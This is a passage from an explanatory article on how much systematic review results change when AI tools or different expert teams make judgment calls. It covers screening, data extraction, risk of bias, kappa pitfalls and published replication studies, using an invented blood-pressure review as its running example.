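# How far conclusions can drift when AI predicts expert judgments in systematic reviews

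## Systematic reviews, judgment calls and what it means for an AI to predict them

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a question, using methods set in advance. Clinical guidelines, drug licensing and insurance coverage all draw on such reviews, as Lasserson, Thomas and Higgins explain in *Starting a review* (2024). Their chapter opens the handbook of Cochrane, an international network of researchers that produces systematic reviews and sets standards for them. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of several studies into one figure, the pooled estimate.

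Systematic reviews follow explicit methods, but Lasserson and colleagues write that preparing one "is complex and involves many judgements". Some of these are judgment calls, decisions on which competent experts can defensibly differ.

AI systems now make many of these decisions. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 89% of 253 reviewers, health technology assessors and guideline developers had used an automation tool, most often to sort search results. Tools built on large language models also answer questions about whole papers. When a question has no single right answer, the tool's answer is in effect a prediction of what an expert would have decided.

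### One review, step by step

Take an invented review that asks whether supervised walking programmes lower blood pressure in older adults.

Reviewers usually frame a question about a treatment by its population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In this example, these are older adults, a supervised walking programme, usual care, and systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two figures in a reading, in millimetres of mercury, mmHg). The team writes them into a protocol before it looks at any results, so that the results cannot influence its choices. The first judgment call is the minimum age for "older" adults, which the team sets at 65. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) use the same example in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, where they write that a minimum of 60, 65, 70 or 75 would be reasonable and that the choice among them is usually arbitrary.

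A search of several databases brings up 1,000 records. One is a conference abstract whose results no later article confirmed. If the team keeps it, unverified numbers may enter the review, but dropping it tilts the review further towards journal articles, and whether research reaches a journal can depend on what it found.

**Screening.** The team now decides which records are eligible, first from titles and abstracts and then from full texts. Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide on eligibility independently, with a procedure agreed beforehand for settling disagreements. One trial recruited people from the age of 58, and four in five of them were over 65. The protocol does not cover trials in which most but not all participants meet the age criterion. The team includes the trial and ends up with ten in total.

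During **data extraction**, two reviewers take the numbers and facts they need from each trial report. The trial that recruited from age 58 measured blood pressure at twelve weeks, when the programme ended, and again at six months, so the reviewers have to choose one. Another trial reports average readings but no standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual readings spread. The reviewers can estimate it from similar trials or leave this trial out of the pooled estimate.

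In the **risk-of-bias assessment**, the team rates how likely each trial's design or conduct is to have distorted its result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool that Cochrane recommends. It covers five areas: randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. Reviewers answer set questions with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information". An algorithm uses the answers to propose a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewers may override if they give a reason.

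An experienced trials unit ran one of the ten trials, but the trial report doesn't describe how the unit kept staff from learning which group the next patient would join. Higgins and colleagues accept "probably yes, they concealed it" for a large trial that such a unit ran for a regulator. For a small trial from the same kind of unit, one reviewer may also answer "probably yes", while another may enter "no information".

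**Meta-analysis.** The pooled estimate is a weighted average of the ten results. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that every trial estimates the same underlying effect, while a random-effects analysis allows the effect to vary from trial to trial and gives small trials relatively more weight. Statisticians have no settled rule for choosing between them. This team uses a fixed-effect analysis and gets a reduction of 3.0 mmHg.

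Most reviewers of treatments rate the certainty of the evidence as a whole with a system called GRADE, which has four levels, high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and drops if the trials are at risk of bias, contradict one another, address the question only indirectly or give an imprecise answer, or if other trials probably went unpublished. The team takes off one level for imprecision. Six of its ten trials are rated "some concerns" for risk of bias, and *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) allows reviewers to treat that rating as either no limitation or a serious one. A serious limitation takes off another level, so the final grade is moderate or low depending on which the reviewers choose.

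**Conclusion.** The certainty grade affects how the team words its conclusion. In a sample table on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, Schünemann and colleagues pair moderate certainty with "probably decreases" and low certainty with "may decrease". The team also has to decide, without a formula to settle it, whether 3 mmHg is enough to matter to a patient.

### Effect sizes and their uncertainty

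Suppose each of the ten trials had 31 people in each group. In one trial, the walkers finished with an average of 138 mmHg and the other group with 142. The effect size, which measures how much difference the treatment made, is a reduction of 4 mmHg. When the outcome is an event, such as a blood clot, reviewers often use a risk ratio instead. In another sample table from Schünemann and colleagues, compression stockings on long flights have a risk ratio of 0.10 for clots without symptoms, which would reduce a risk of 10 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000.

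The standard error expresses how much the estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the trial with 62 new participants. With a standard deviation of 15 mmHg, it is 15 × √(1/31 + 1/31), or about 3.8. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so here it runs from a reduction of 11.4 mmHg to an increase of 3.4 mmHg. If all the assumptions behind the procedure hold, 95% of the intervals it yields over many uses will contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn against reading this as a 95% chance that the truth lies inside a particular interval.

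Statistical significance reduces the same information to a yes or no. The P value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the treatment had no effect and every other assumption held. By convention, researchers call a result significant when P is 0.05 or less, which for an estimate like this one happens when the 95% interval excludes zero. This single trial has a P value of about 0.29, so its result is not significant. That does not show that walking has no effect, because the interval also contains reductions large enough to matter.

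Pooling trials narrows the confidence interval. Each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, so a trial four times as large, with half the standard error, counts four times as much. Pooling ten trials of equal size lowers the standard error from 3.8 to 1.2, so the pooled reduction of 3.0 mmHg has an interval from 0.6 to 5.4 and a P value of about 0.01.

That interval allows for chance in who took part in the trials but treats every judgment call as settled. Greenland and colleagues point out that a P value depends on every assumption behind it, including assumptions about how the analysts conducted and selected their analyses. A second team that set the age limit at 60 would get its own estimate and interval, and nobody could tell from the first team's interval how far away the second estimate would be.

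### Scoring an AI, and why kappa can mislead

Scoring an AI requires a reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct. Suppose the standard is the team's final list of ten trials, and an AI screens the same 1,000 records. It keeps nine of the ten, so its sensitivity, the share of eligible records it keeps, is 90%. It rejects 891 of the other 990, so its specificity, the share of ineligible records it rejects, is also 90%. Someone can read the 99 records it wrongly kept in an afternoon, but wrongly rejecting one eligible record removes a tenth of the evidence from the review.

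Two reviewers, or a reviewer and an AI, can also be compared without declaring either of them right. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they give the same answer, but some of that would happen by luck. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. An awkward side effect of correcting for chance is that kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* with two veterinary examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. The researchers rearranged the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, without changing the number of disagreements.

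| | Real answers | Rearranged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both examiners said yes | 52 | 27 |
| Both examiners said no | 1 | 26 |
| Examiners disagreed | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 88% | 88% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0.77 |

When nearly every answer is "yes", two people who hardly looked would still agree most of the time. Chance agreement is therefore high, and seven disagreements are enough to remove most of the possible agreement above it. The same problem arises in screening, where most answers are "no". If two reviewers each keep 20 of 1,000 records and have only ten in common, their raw agreement is 98% but their kappa is 0.49. Someone who rejected all 1,000 records unread would also agree with either reviewer 98% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

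So neither figure is much use alone. Kowalska and colleagues advise caution when comparing kappas between studies with different balances of "yes" and "no" answers, and they describe separate agreement figures for each answer that help with interpretation. For the real dogs, agreement was 94% on "yes" but 22% on "no", which shows that the examiners could not agree on which animals to rule out.

### Mistakes, ambiguous instructions and defensible disagreement

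A count of disagreements combines cases that call for quite different responses. Page, Moher and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons why repeating a review might give a different result in *The REPRISE project*, a plan for repeating published reviews. The original team may have made errors, such as missing an eligible study or entering a number wrongly, or the two teams may have made different judgments about what to search, include, collect and combine. Disagreements caused by ambiguous instructions are worth treating as a third category.

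A mistake is an answer that the person who gave it would withdraw after seeing the evidence again. For example, a reviewer might enter each group's standard error of the mean as its standard deviation. In a trial with 31 people per group, this error multiplies the trial's weight by 31, so one small trial outweighs the other nine combined. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of extracted data items contain errors, most of them minor.

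Two careful reviewers can interpret an ambiguous instruction differently. If they are told to "take the blood pressure at the end of the study", one might record the twelve-week figure and the other the six-month figure. Rewriting the instruction to specify the time point removes the difference, but somebody still has to choose the time point, and that choice may itself be a judgment call.

A disagreement is defensible if it persists when both reviewers have read the same passage and have the same clear instruction. The trial from the experienced unit is an example, because its report doesn't describe allocation concealment. More care will not remove this kind of disagreement. Reviewers normally discuss such cases and publish one answer, which is sensible, but readers then can't see that the other answer was also defensible.

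Long, Boscardin and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination vs interpretation*, tried to sort real differences in this way. They had a language model answer 17 questions about each of 187 papers and compared its answers with those in a published review of AI in medical education. The two differed on 24.2% of answers. Differences of interpretation made up 18.3% of all answers, human inaccuracies 4.4% and AI inaccuracies 1.5%. These proportions may not hold for a review of blood pressure trials, because several of the questions were open to interpretation and another language model checked the answers against the papers. A scorer who took the published answers as the reference standard would have counted all of these differences as AI errors.

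Long and colleagues also suggest looking for ambiguous wording before people start work by running the AI several times on the same question and checking whether its answers vary. This takes little effort and is probably useful, but stable answers from one model do not show that experts would agree.

### What the AI might be predicting

"Matching expert judgment" can mean matching one named expert, matching most experts, or being correct. Long and colleagues reworded their prompts until agreement with the earlier human answers stopped improving, which tuned the system to match one particular team.

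The three targets can all have different answers. Suppose 100 experts rate the randomization in the trial from the experienced unit. Sixty trust the unit and choose "low risk", and 40 choose "some concerns". Dr Osei, who leads the review, is one of the 40. The unit later releases records showing that recruiters could read the coming allocations off a list on the wall, which makes the correct rating "high risk". An AI should therefore answer "some concerns" if it is predicting Dr Osei's rating, "low risk" if it is predicting the majority's, and "high risk" if it is predicting the correct one.

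An AI's score also depends on what its answers are compared with. On items that split experts 60/40, an AI that always gives the majority answer scores 100% against the majority but only 60% against an expert picked at random. Two experts picked at random agree even less often, 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The AI can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with one another without being any closer to the truth than they are. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014) gives the usual terms, which are validity for agreement with a gold standard and reliability for agreement between raters when no gold standard exists.

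For many judgment calls, such as the lower age limit for "older adults", no records like the unit's will ever turn up to show the correct answer. An AI can predict only how experts would divide on these calls, and a single answer hides that division. A review that takes the majority answer on every call also isn't a typical expert's review. If a review contains ten calls that each split experts 60/40, and an expert's answers are independent of one another, only about 6 experts in 1,000 would side with the majority on all ten.

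### Drift

This matters to a patient or a guideline panel if it changes the review's conclusion. Drift is the change in a review's estimate or conclusion when some judgment calls are answered differently. It can occur at three levels.

In the mildest kind of drift, the estimate shifts but the conclusion stays the same. The trial that recruited from age 58 found a reduction of 11 mmHg at twelve weeks and 7 mmHg at six months. If the team uses the six-month figure, the pooled reduction falls from 3.0 to 2.6 mmHg, with an interval from 0.2 to 5.0.

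The next kind of change is in the result's direction or statistical significance. If the team instead excludes that trial because a fifth of its participants were too young, the pooled reduction is 2.1 mmHg, and the interval runs from a reduction of 4.6 to an increase of 0.4, so the result is no longer significant. A change of direction would be more striking, because walking would appear to raise blood pressure. A loss of significance can sound worse than it is, because 0.05 is only a convention and the estimate here has moved by less than one standard error. Anyone reporting such a change should also give the size of the shift.

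The last level is a changed recommendation, which can happen without the other two. Suppose a guideline panel has agreed to recommend walking programmes only if the evidence is of at least moderate certainty. If a reviewer treats "some concerns" as a serious limitation and lowers the grade from moderate to low, the panel no longer recommends the programmes, even though the estimate is still 3.0 mmHg. An estimate can also change substantially without changing the panel's advice.

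For someone running or judging an AI-assisted review, it is therefore more useful to ask whether the AI's result is within the range that competent experts would have reached than how often the AI matched a reviewer. If expert teams working on the ten trials would have reached results between 1.9 and 3.4 mmHg, an AI result of 2.1 is unremarkable, even if it differs from the published review on a dozen judgment calls, but a result of 0.8 needs explaining, even if every call behind it looks reasonable. A result inside the range can still be wrong, since experts can all wrongly trust the same trials unit. Estimating the range requires finding out how much experts disagree.

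## How much experts disagree at each step of a review

Researchers have mostly measured disagreement one step at a time. Some gave several people the same task and counted how often their answers differed. Others checked published reviews against the original trial reports, or compared each reviewer's decisions with the team's final list of studies. These methods produce similar-looking percentages that measure different things, so it is necessary to work out what each figure below measures before using it to calculate drift.

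### Searching

Anyone who runs the same search terms in the same database, up to the same date, should find about the same number of records. Rethlefsen, Brigham and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review search strategies are poorly reported and not reproducible*, tested this on 453 database searches from 100 reviews. They could make a fair comparison for only 88 searches, because the others lacked essential details, would not run, needed an expert's guesswork to reconstruct, or came without a record count. Forty-seven of the 88 came within 10% of the original count, including three that matched exactly. Six differed by more than 1,000%.

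The 88 were among the better-reported searches, so published searches as a whole are probably harder to repeat than these were. A different count may not matter, though, because extra irrelevant records don't change the pooled estimate. Rethlefsen and colleagues did not check whether the repeated searches found the same records, or whether the reviews would have included different trials.

Little of this variation is disagreement between experts. Databases change over time, and the same database works differently on different platforms. In *A new method for testing reproducibility in systematic reviews was developed*, copying one review's complete MEDLINE search returned 462 records, compared with the original reviewers' 518. The search of Embase, another medical database, had to be rewritten for a new platform, and the two counts were 142 and 86. Mistakes are also common. Rethlefsen and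 colleagues found at least one in 163 of the 291 searches that had enough detail to attempt, often a missing bracket or a wrong field code, although many of these mistakes did not stop the search from being repeatable.

Experts also fill the gaps in a written search differently. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, the report of the REPRISE replications, two information specialists re-ran the same 45 searches, and their result counts differed by more than 10% on 14 of them. All these studies started from an existing search. Two experts who each designed a search from scratch would make many more judgment calls, which these figures don't cover.

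### Screening

*Single-reviewer abstract screening misses 13% of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) is a randomized trial of screening with 280 volunteers from 60 countries, recruited through Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform. After a training exercise, each volunteer screened 100 abstracts on either a drug topic or a public health topic. About 12 people judged each abstract, and the researchers compared their decisions with two published reviews. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies, while a pair missed 3% if records that either person kept stayed in. However, a pair correctly rejected 69% of the irrelevant records, compared with 79% for a single screener.

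These results roughly show how independent people's misses were. One person missed 13.4% of relevant studies. If two people's misses were independent, both would miss a relevant study 1.8% of the time (0.134 × 0.134), but the observed figure was 2.5%. Most misses were therefore one person's lapse, which a second reader would catch, though people in general seem to have misjudged a few abstracts.

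Volunteers may screen less well than a professional team. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) covers 25 reviews from an American evidence centre, in which 85 reviewers made about 279,000 decisions on abstracts. Of these decisions, 10.8% conflicted with the final list of included studies, with rates from 5.8% to 21.1% across clinical areas.

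Most of the "errors" behind this one-in-nine rate were probably good decisions. The team settled the final list only after reading full papers, so a reviewer who rightly kept a doubtful abstract was counted as wrong if the paper showed that the trial was ineligible. The published averages allow a rough estimate of how common this was. About 5.5% of records ended up in the reviews. Each had two decisions, at most one of which can have been a rejection, because a record that both reviewers rejected was dropped. Wrong rejections therefore made up no more than about 2.7% of all decisions, which leaves at least 8% that were decisions to keep records later ruled out on full text. The figures do not include relevant studies that both reviewers rejected.

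Wang and colleagues suggest that an automated tool with an error rate similar to a human's may be good enough to work alongside a human reviewer. The total error rate is a poor test, because a tool that rejected every record unread would have had an error rate of only 5.5% in these reviews. The share of eligible studies missed is a much safer baseline.

Relatively few published reviews report a kappa for their screeners, and teams with poor agreement may be less keen to publish one. The reported kappas average about 0.8 for abstracts and slightly less for full texts, which most people would call good agreement. At a kappa of 0.82, two reviewers who each keep 100 of 1,000 records agree on keeping 84 and disagree about 32, so more than a quarter of the records that either reviewer kept are in dispute.

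Missed studies can change a review's conclusions substantially or not at all. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* describes an earlier comparison by the same team of single and double screening across several studies, in which single screening missed a median of 5% of eligible studies (range 0% to 58%). The paper also describes two other investigations of how missed studies affected conclusions. One found no change, while the other found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

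Most of the measured disagreement at the abstract stage comes from reviewers' lapses and from abstracts that leave out information reviewers need. Defensible disagreement is more likely at the full-text stage, when both reviewers have the facts but the protocol doesn't settle the case, as with the walking trial that recruited people from the age of 58.

### Data extraction

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked the data in 201 reviews of treatment harms against their sources. The reviews contained 829 meta-analyses with 10,386 trials. For each trial, the researchers looked for the review's four numbers (events and participants in each group) in the trial report, its supplements, the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and company websites. They could not reproduce the numbers for 1,762 trials, or 17%. The share of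 individual numbers that were wrong is probably lower, because a trial was counted if even one of its four numbers was wrong.

Xu and colleagues did not show that all 1,762 cases they call errors were mistakes. In 867 cases the reviewers entered a wrong number. One review, for example, recorded 482 people with heart failure in a trial that reported 68, because someone had copied the number who stopped treatment due to side effects. In another 33 cases the reviewers swapped the two groups, and in 115 they left out an eligible trial, included an ineligible one or counted one twice. These three types add up to about 10% of all the trials.

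The remaining 747 cases, about 7% of the trials, are less clear. In 526 of them, the trial report defined the outcome ambiguously or did not report it, and nobody could tell where the review's number came from. In the other 221, the trial report did not mention the harm and the reviewers entered zero. Some of the 747 were surely mistakes. For example, one review listed 9 and 17 people with heart failure in a trial that reported 14 heart problems of all kinds. But entering zero may be reasonable if the outcome is so serious that the trial's investigators would be unlikely to leave it out.

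Xu and colleagues corrected 288 meta-analyses that contained errors but none of the ambiguous type. The pooled effect changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (13%). The effect changed direction in 10 (3.5%), and 19 (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance. The corrections reduced the effect in 151 meta-analyses and increased it in 137, roughly what one would expect if the mistakes were mostly independent of each other.

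A much smaller study, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler, 2013), separates mistakes from judgment calls more cleanly. It compared three reviews of whether people with a broken hip do better with a total or a partial hip replacement. The researchers used data from their own review, one of the three, as the baseline and checked what the other two had taken from the same trials for three outcomes. When a number differed from the baseline, they called it an error if it matched nothing in the trial report, and a difference of selection if the report offered several usable numbers.

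Depending on the outcome and the review, errors affected 8% to 17% of the numbers and differences of selection affected 8% to 42%. In total, there were 15 errors (11%) and 31 differences of selection (23%) among 136 numbers, so about two-thirds of the differences came from choices rather than errors. These counts are small, and a single disputed trial could contribute several of them.

The choices were ordinary. In one trial, three patients with a partial replacement had had a second operation and three more were waiting for one. One review counted three and the other two counted six. In another trial, the number of repeat operations in the two groups was 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 4 and 3, depending on whether "revision" included repairing a wound or operating on the other hip. Carroll and colleagues think there are good arguments for several of these choices, but they consider some doubtful,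 such as counting deaths at six months as deaths at one year. The two other reviews did not explain these choices.

The pooled results were similar, but not all were statistically significant. For repeat operations over the longest follow-up, Carroll and colleagues' data gave a risk ratio of 0.33, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.64. In another review, it was 0.47, with an interval from 0.22 to 1.01.

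These outcomes were simple counts. Outcomes such as pain, mood or blood pressure give reviewers more results to choose from. *An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results*, a plan for a study of this problem, lists ways one trial can offer several eligible results, including different scales, time points and comparison groups, final readings or changes from the start, and different rules about which participants to count. A trial that reports pain on two scales, at three time points, both as final scores and as changes, offers 12 eligible results (2 × 3 × 2).

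In 2009, Tendal, Higgins and colleagues measured how much people differ when they extract continuous and rating-scale data from trial reports (*Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales*). Their observers calculated standardized mean differences, which divide each trial's effect by its standard deviation so that results from different scales can be averaged. Of 100 pooled results that individual observers calculated, 14 led to a different conclusion from the published review's. The observers chose different time points, scales, control groups and calculations, disagreed about whether a trial belonged in the analysis, and made mistakes. Tendal and colleagues note that the disagreements were often larger than the effects of commonly used treatments. The 14% mixes choices with mistakes, but it is more useful to a reader of the review than an error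 rate because it measures how often the conclusion changed.

### Risk of bias and certainty

Ratings of bias depend heavily on the tool. In *The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Shrier, Boivin and colleagues (2008) began scoring 23 trials of intravenous magnesium after a heart attack on two quality scales, the Chalmers and the Jadad. The data collectors agreed so poorly on the Chalmers scores that the team dropped that scale and used only the Jadad.

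Agreement also varies between questions within a tool and between pairs of raters. On AMSTAR, a checklist for judging whole reviews, raters agree well on whether the reviewers provided a list of included and excluded studies, because they only have to look for the list. They agree much less on whether the reviewers combined the results appropriately, which requires them to decide what "appropriately" means. The current Cochrane tool for trials also mixes nearly factual questions, such as whether a report describes the random sequence, with questions of judgment, such as whether missing data could have affected the result.

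Small disagreements can also add up. In the Cochrane tool, a trial is rated low risk overall only if it is rated low risk in all five areas. Suppose one reviewer rates a trial low risk in every area, and a second, equally competent reviewer has an independent 10% chance of being stricter in each. The second reviewer will also rate the trial low risk overall only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Reviewers who agree 90% of the time on each area can therefore agree much less often on the overall rating, which is the one that affects the conclusion.

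For these reasons, it is better to measure agreement on risk of bias within the review itself than to use a figure from elsewhere. This takes little extra work, because two trained reviewers typically do the assessment anyway (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022, *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*). The team only has to save both sets of ratings before the reviewers discuss them, and to record for each difference whether one reviewer had overlooked something.

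Certainty ratings build on the risk-of-bias ratings and add further decisions. Shrier and colleagues report that the group behind GRADE also found a lack of consensus when reviewers rated the same data. The group attributed this to some reviewers considering the data sparse while others did not. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much data is enough. A review usually produces only a handful of certainty ratings, too few for a stable kappa. Recording which other grade a reviewer would have defended, and why, is more useful than reporting percent agreement, because the team can then check whether that grade would change the recommendation.

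### Reading the same results

Reviewers can agree on the trials, the numbers and the pooled estimate and still come to different conclusions. Shrier and colleagues studied this using the magnesium trials. Their eight participants, who included two cardiologists, other physicians and an epidemiologist, had all published systematic reviews or meta-analyses. Each received six packages of evidence in chronological order, covering the first 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 and finally all 23 trials. The packages contained the new trial reports, summaries of earlier review articles, and meta-analyses that were the same for all eight. Shrier and colleagues told the participants to ignore anything else they knew.

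After each package, the reviewers said whether magnesium had now been shown to help, whether it eventually would be, and whether they would recommend it.

After ten trials with 3,685 patients, the evidence was fairly consistent. The odds ratio (the odds of dying with magnesium divided by the odds without it) was 0.64 in the fixed-effect analysis and 0.66 in the random-effects analysis, and both were statistically significant. Five reviewers agreed that magnesium had been shown to help, two were unsure and one disagreed. Five would recommend magnesium and three would not.

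The next package included a trial of about 50,000 patients that found no effect. The fixed-effect odds ratio moved to 1.02, meaning no benefit, while the random-effects odds ratio stayed at 0.65 because that method gives small trials more weight. Five reviewers still believed that magnesium had been shown to help, and three now disagreed. The new evidence did not bring them closer to agreement. Between the tenth trial and the last, three reviewers became more negative, one became more positive and four did not change their minds.

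After the first trial, all eight reviewers said no to recommending magnesium. After 3, 5, 20 and 23 trials, they split four to four. With that split, only 12 of the 28 possible pairs of reviewers agree (43%), compared with the 50% expected if each reviewer had decided by tossing a coin.

They gave sensible reasons for both positions in their written comments. One sceptic was almost ready to recommend magnesium after ten trials but wanted another large study because most of the existing ones were small. Another thought the effect was too large to be true and suspected that negative trials had gone unpublished. Some supporters recommended magnesium only for patients who were not receiving clot-dissolving drugs, because of how it was thought to work. One reviewer came to agree that magnesium helped but never recommended it, which is consistent because a recommendation also depends on how a person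 weighs possible harm against possible benefit.

Almost all of this disagreement looks defensible. It is probably also close to a worst case, since Shrier and colleagues chose magnesium partly because earlier meta-analyses and the very large trial were known to conflict. The sample was also small, with eight people who had ties to one university. Still, they already disagreed after three trials, when the two statistical methods gave the same answer and the trials did not contradict one another.

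### What training and clearer instructions can change

Training and checking work best on mistakes. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), 99 postgraduate students in China extracted event counts from ten drug trials and ten trials of other treatments. The researchers chose clearly defined outcomes, so nearly every difference from the trial report was a mistake. Working alone, the students got at least one number wrong in 65% of the drug trials and 60% of the others. After 43 pairs of students compared answers and discussed the differences, the rates fell to 45% and 40%.

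If two students' mistakes were independent, both would have been wrong on about 42% of the drug trials and 36% of the others. The results after checking are close to those figures. Discussion seems to have led to the right answer on most trials that at least one student had got right, but it could do little when both were wrong. These students were mostly not experienced reviewers and were reading in a foreign language, so their error rates are too high to use for a professional team. Zhu and colleagues cite two earlier trials with error rates between 14.5% and 17.7%, in which fully independent double extraction did only slightly better than one person extracting and another checking.

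Training helps with screening if the examples include the difficult cases. For *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*, a review that its authors update as new trials appear, trained volunteers found 109 of the 123 studies that the review team judged eligible. The authors had expected more and partly blame their training module, which had only five practice records even though the rules about eligible participants were complicated.

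Clearer definitions help when people interpret the same words differently. Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the numbers for 20% of drug trials but only 9% of trials of surgery, devices and other treatments. They suggest that bleeding during an operation is easier to define than, say, liver damage. A better definition in the protocol can close some of that gap, but reviewers still can't extract a number that the trial report never gave.

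When reviewers disagree and each choice is defensible, an instruction can raise their kappa without reducing the uncertainty. If the walking review's protocol says "always use the twelve-week reading", its two reviewers' kappa will go up. Another competent team may write "always use the last reading" and reach an equally high kappa with a different pooled estimate. The disagreement is now between teams, so no single review's kappa will show it. *Caveat emptor*, a paper about trials that report many results for one outcome, says that without rules set in advance, reviewers may choose arbitrarily or because they like the result. It also says that a rule such as "take the most common scale" is easy to repeat but may throw out data that readers would have wanted.

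Such rules are still worth having, but high agreement within a well-trained team is weak evidence that another team would reach the same conclusion. Some decisions also can't be settled by instructions. Shrier's eight reviewers were experienced, had identical material and answered the same three questions. A stricter instruction would have had to specify the conclusion itself.

### Baselines for later calculations

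The figures in the table below have different denominators, so adding or averaging them would be misleading. Mistake rates help estimate what a second check would correct, while rates of defensible disagreement help estimate how far another competent team's result might be from this one.

For example, a review with ten trials and one yes-or-no outcome uses 40 extracted numbers. At the rates from the hip reviews, another team would differ on about nine of them because it made different choices and on about four because of a mistake. Those differences would probably cluster in a few awkward trials, which makes them more likely to move the pooled estimate if one of those trials is large.

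| Step | Source and comparison | Result | Main cause of the differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Rethlefsen and colleagues: 88 published searches, run again | 47 within 10% of the original count, 41 not | Poor reporting, database changes and mistakes |
| Abstract screening | Gartlehner and colleagues: 280 volunteers, 2,000 abstracts | One person misses 13% of relevant studies, a pair 3% | Mostly individual lapses |
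| Abstract screening | Wang and colleagues: 85 reviewers, about 279,000 decisions | 10.8% differ from the final list | Mostly cautious inclusions |
| Extraction of event counts | Xu and colleagues: 10,386 trials checked against their sources | 17% not reproducible | Mistakes in about 10% of trials, unclear origin in about 7% |
| Extraction of event counts | Carroll and colleagues: 136 numbers in two reviews, compared with a third | 34% differ | Choices 23%, mistakes 11% |
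| Extraction from scales | Tendal and colleagues: 100 pooled results recalculated by individual observers | 14 lead to a different conclusion | Choices and mistakes together |
| Risk of bias | The review's own two raters, before discussion | Measure in each review | Depends on the tool, the question and the raters |
| Certainty | The review's own raters, before discussion | Record each defensible alternative grade | Mostly judgment |
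| Interpretation | Shrier and colleagues: eight reviewers, identical data | Four to four on recommending treatment after 3, 5, 20 and 23 trials; 43% of pairs agree | Almost all judgment, on a controversial question |

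## How much the result changes when a review is repeated

A second team can measure directly how far the pooled estimate moves by repeating the review and comparing results. Error and disagreement rates for single steps don't show this, because some differences cancel out and others concern trials that carry little weight. Repeating a review takes a lot of work, and only a few groups have done it.

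### Ten reviews repeated by a second team

The most careful attempt to repeat reviews comes from REPRISE, a project that Page and colleagues planned in 2021. In *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, Hamilton and colleagues repeated parts of ten reviews of health treatments, on topics such as vitamin D for metabolic syndrome, methadone in pregnancy and sleep deprivation for depression. Two information specialists re-ran the searches, and two experienced reviewers repeated the first meta-analysis in each review, from judging which full articles were eligible to calculating the pooled estimate.

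At first, the replicators had the original team's question, eligibility criteria and statistical method, but not its decisions or results. After the replicators submitted their results, the researchers compared the two sets of decisions, looked for the cause of each difference and recalculated the estimates without the replicators' mistakes.

This design left out several sources of variation. When two specialists repeated the 43 searches, one's record count differed from the original by more than 10% on 25 of them, and the other's did on 21. These differences couldn't affect the pooled estimates, because the replicators received the articles that the original team had already found. The replicators also didn't screen abstracts, and they used the original risk-of-bias ratings where eligibility depended on them. A fully independent team's results would probably have differed more from the published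 ones.

The replicators and the original teams disagreed about the eligibility of 13 of 185 articles (kappa 0.82). Agreement was perfect in four reviews but poor in some others. Kappa was 0.31 in a review of surgery for oesophageal cancer, where the replicators included 11 studies and the original team included 8. The two teams pooled different sets of studies in six of the ten reviews. Four of the 13 disagreements arose because the study's coordinator had given the replicators incomplete or incorrect criteria, and four because the published criteria were incomplete or ambiguous. Three came from mistakes by the replicators, and two had no clear cause.

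The extracted results differed more often. Of 46 study results that both teams extracted, 19 (41%) differed for reasons other than software. In eight of these, the original reviewers had not fully explained how to choose among several results in the same article, and in seven, the teams had read slightly different values off a graph. Three differences came from mistakes by the original reviewers, and one remained unexplained.

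Very little of the change comes from the calculation itself. In *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) recalculated meta-analyses from the numbers the original reviewers had extracted. They had enough data for 111 meta-analyses and came within 10% of the published result for 104. None changed direction or statistical significance. So when a repeated review gives a different answer, the choice of studies and numbers is a much more likely cause than the arithmetic.

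### How large a difference counts

Hamilton and colleagues called a meta-analysis "fully replicable" if both the pooled estimate and the width of its confidence interval were within 10% of the original. They called a difference "meaningful" if the estimate changed direction or the result gained or lost statistical significance.

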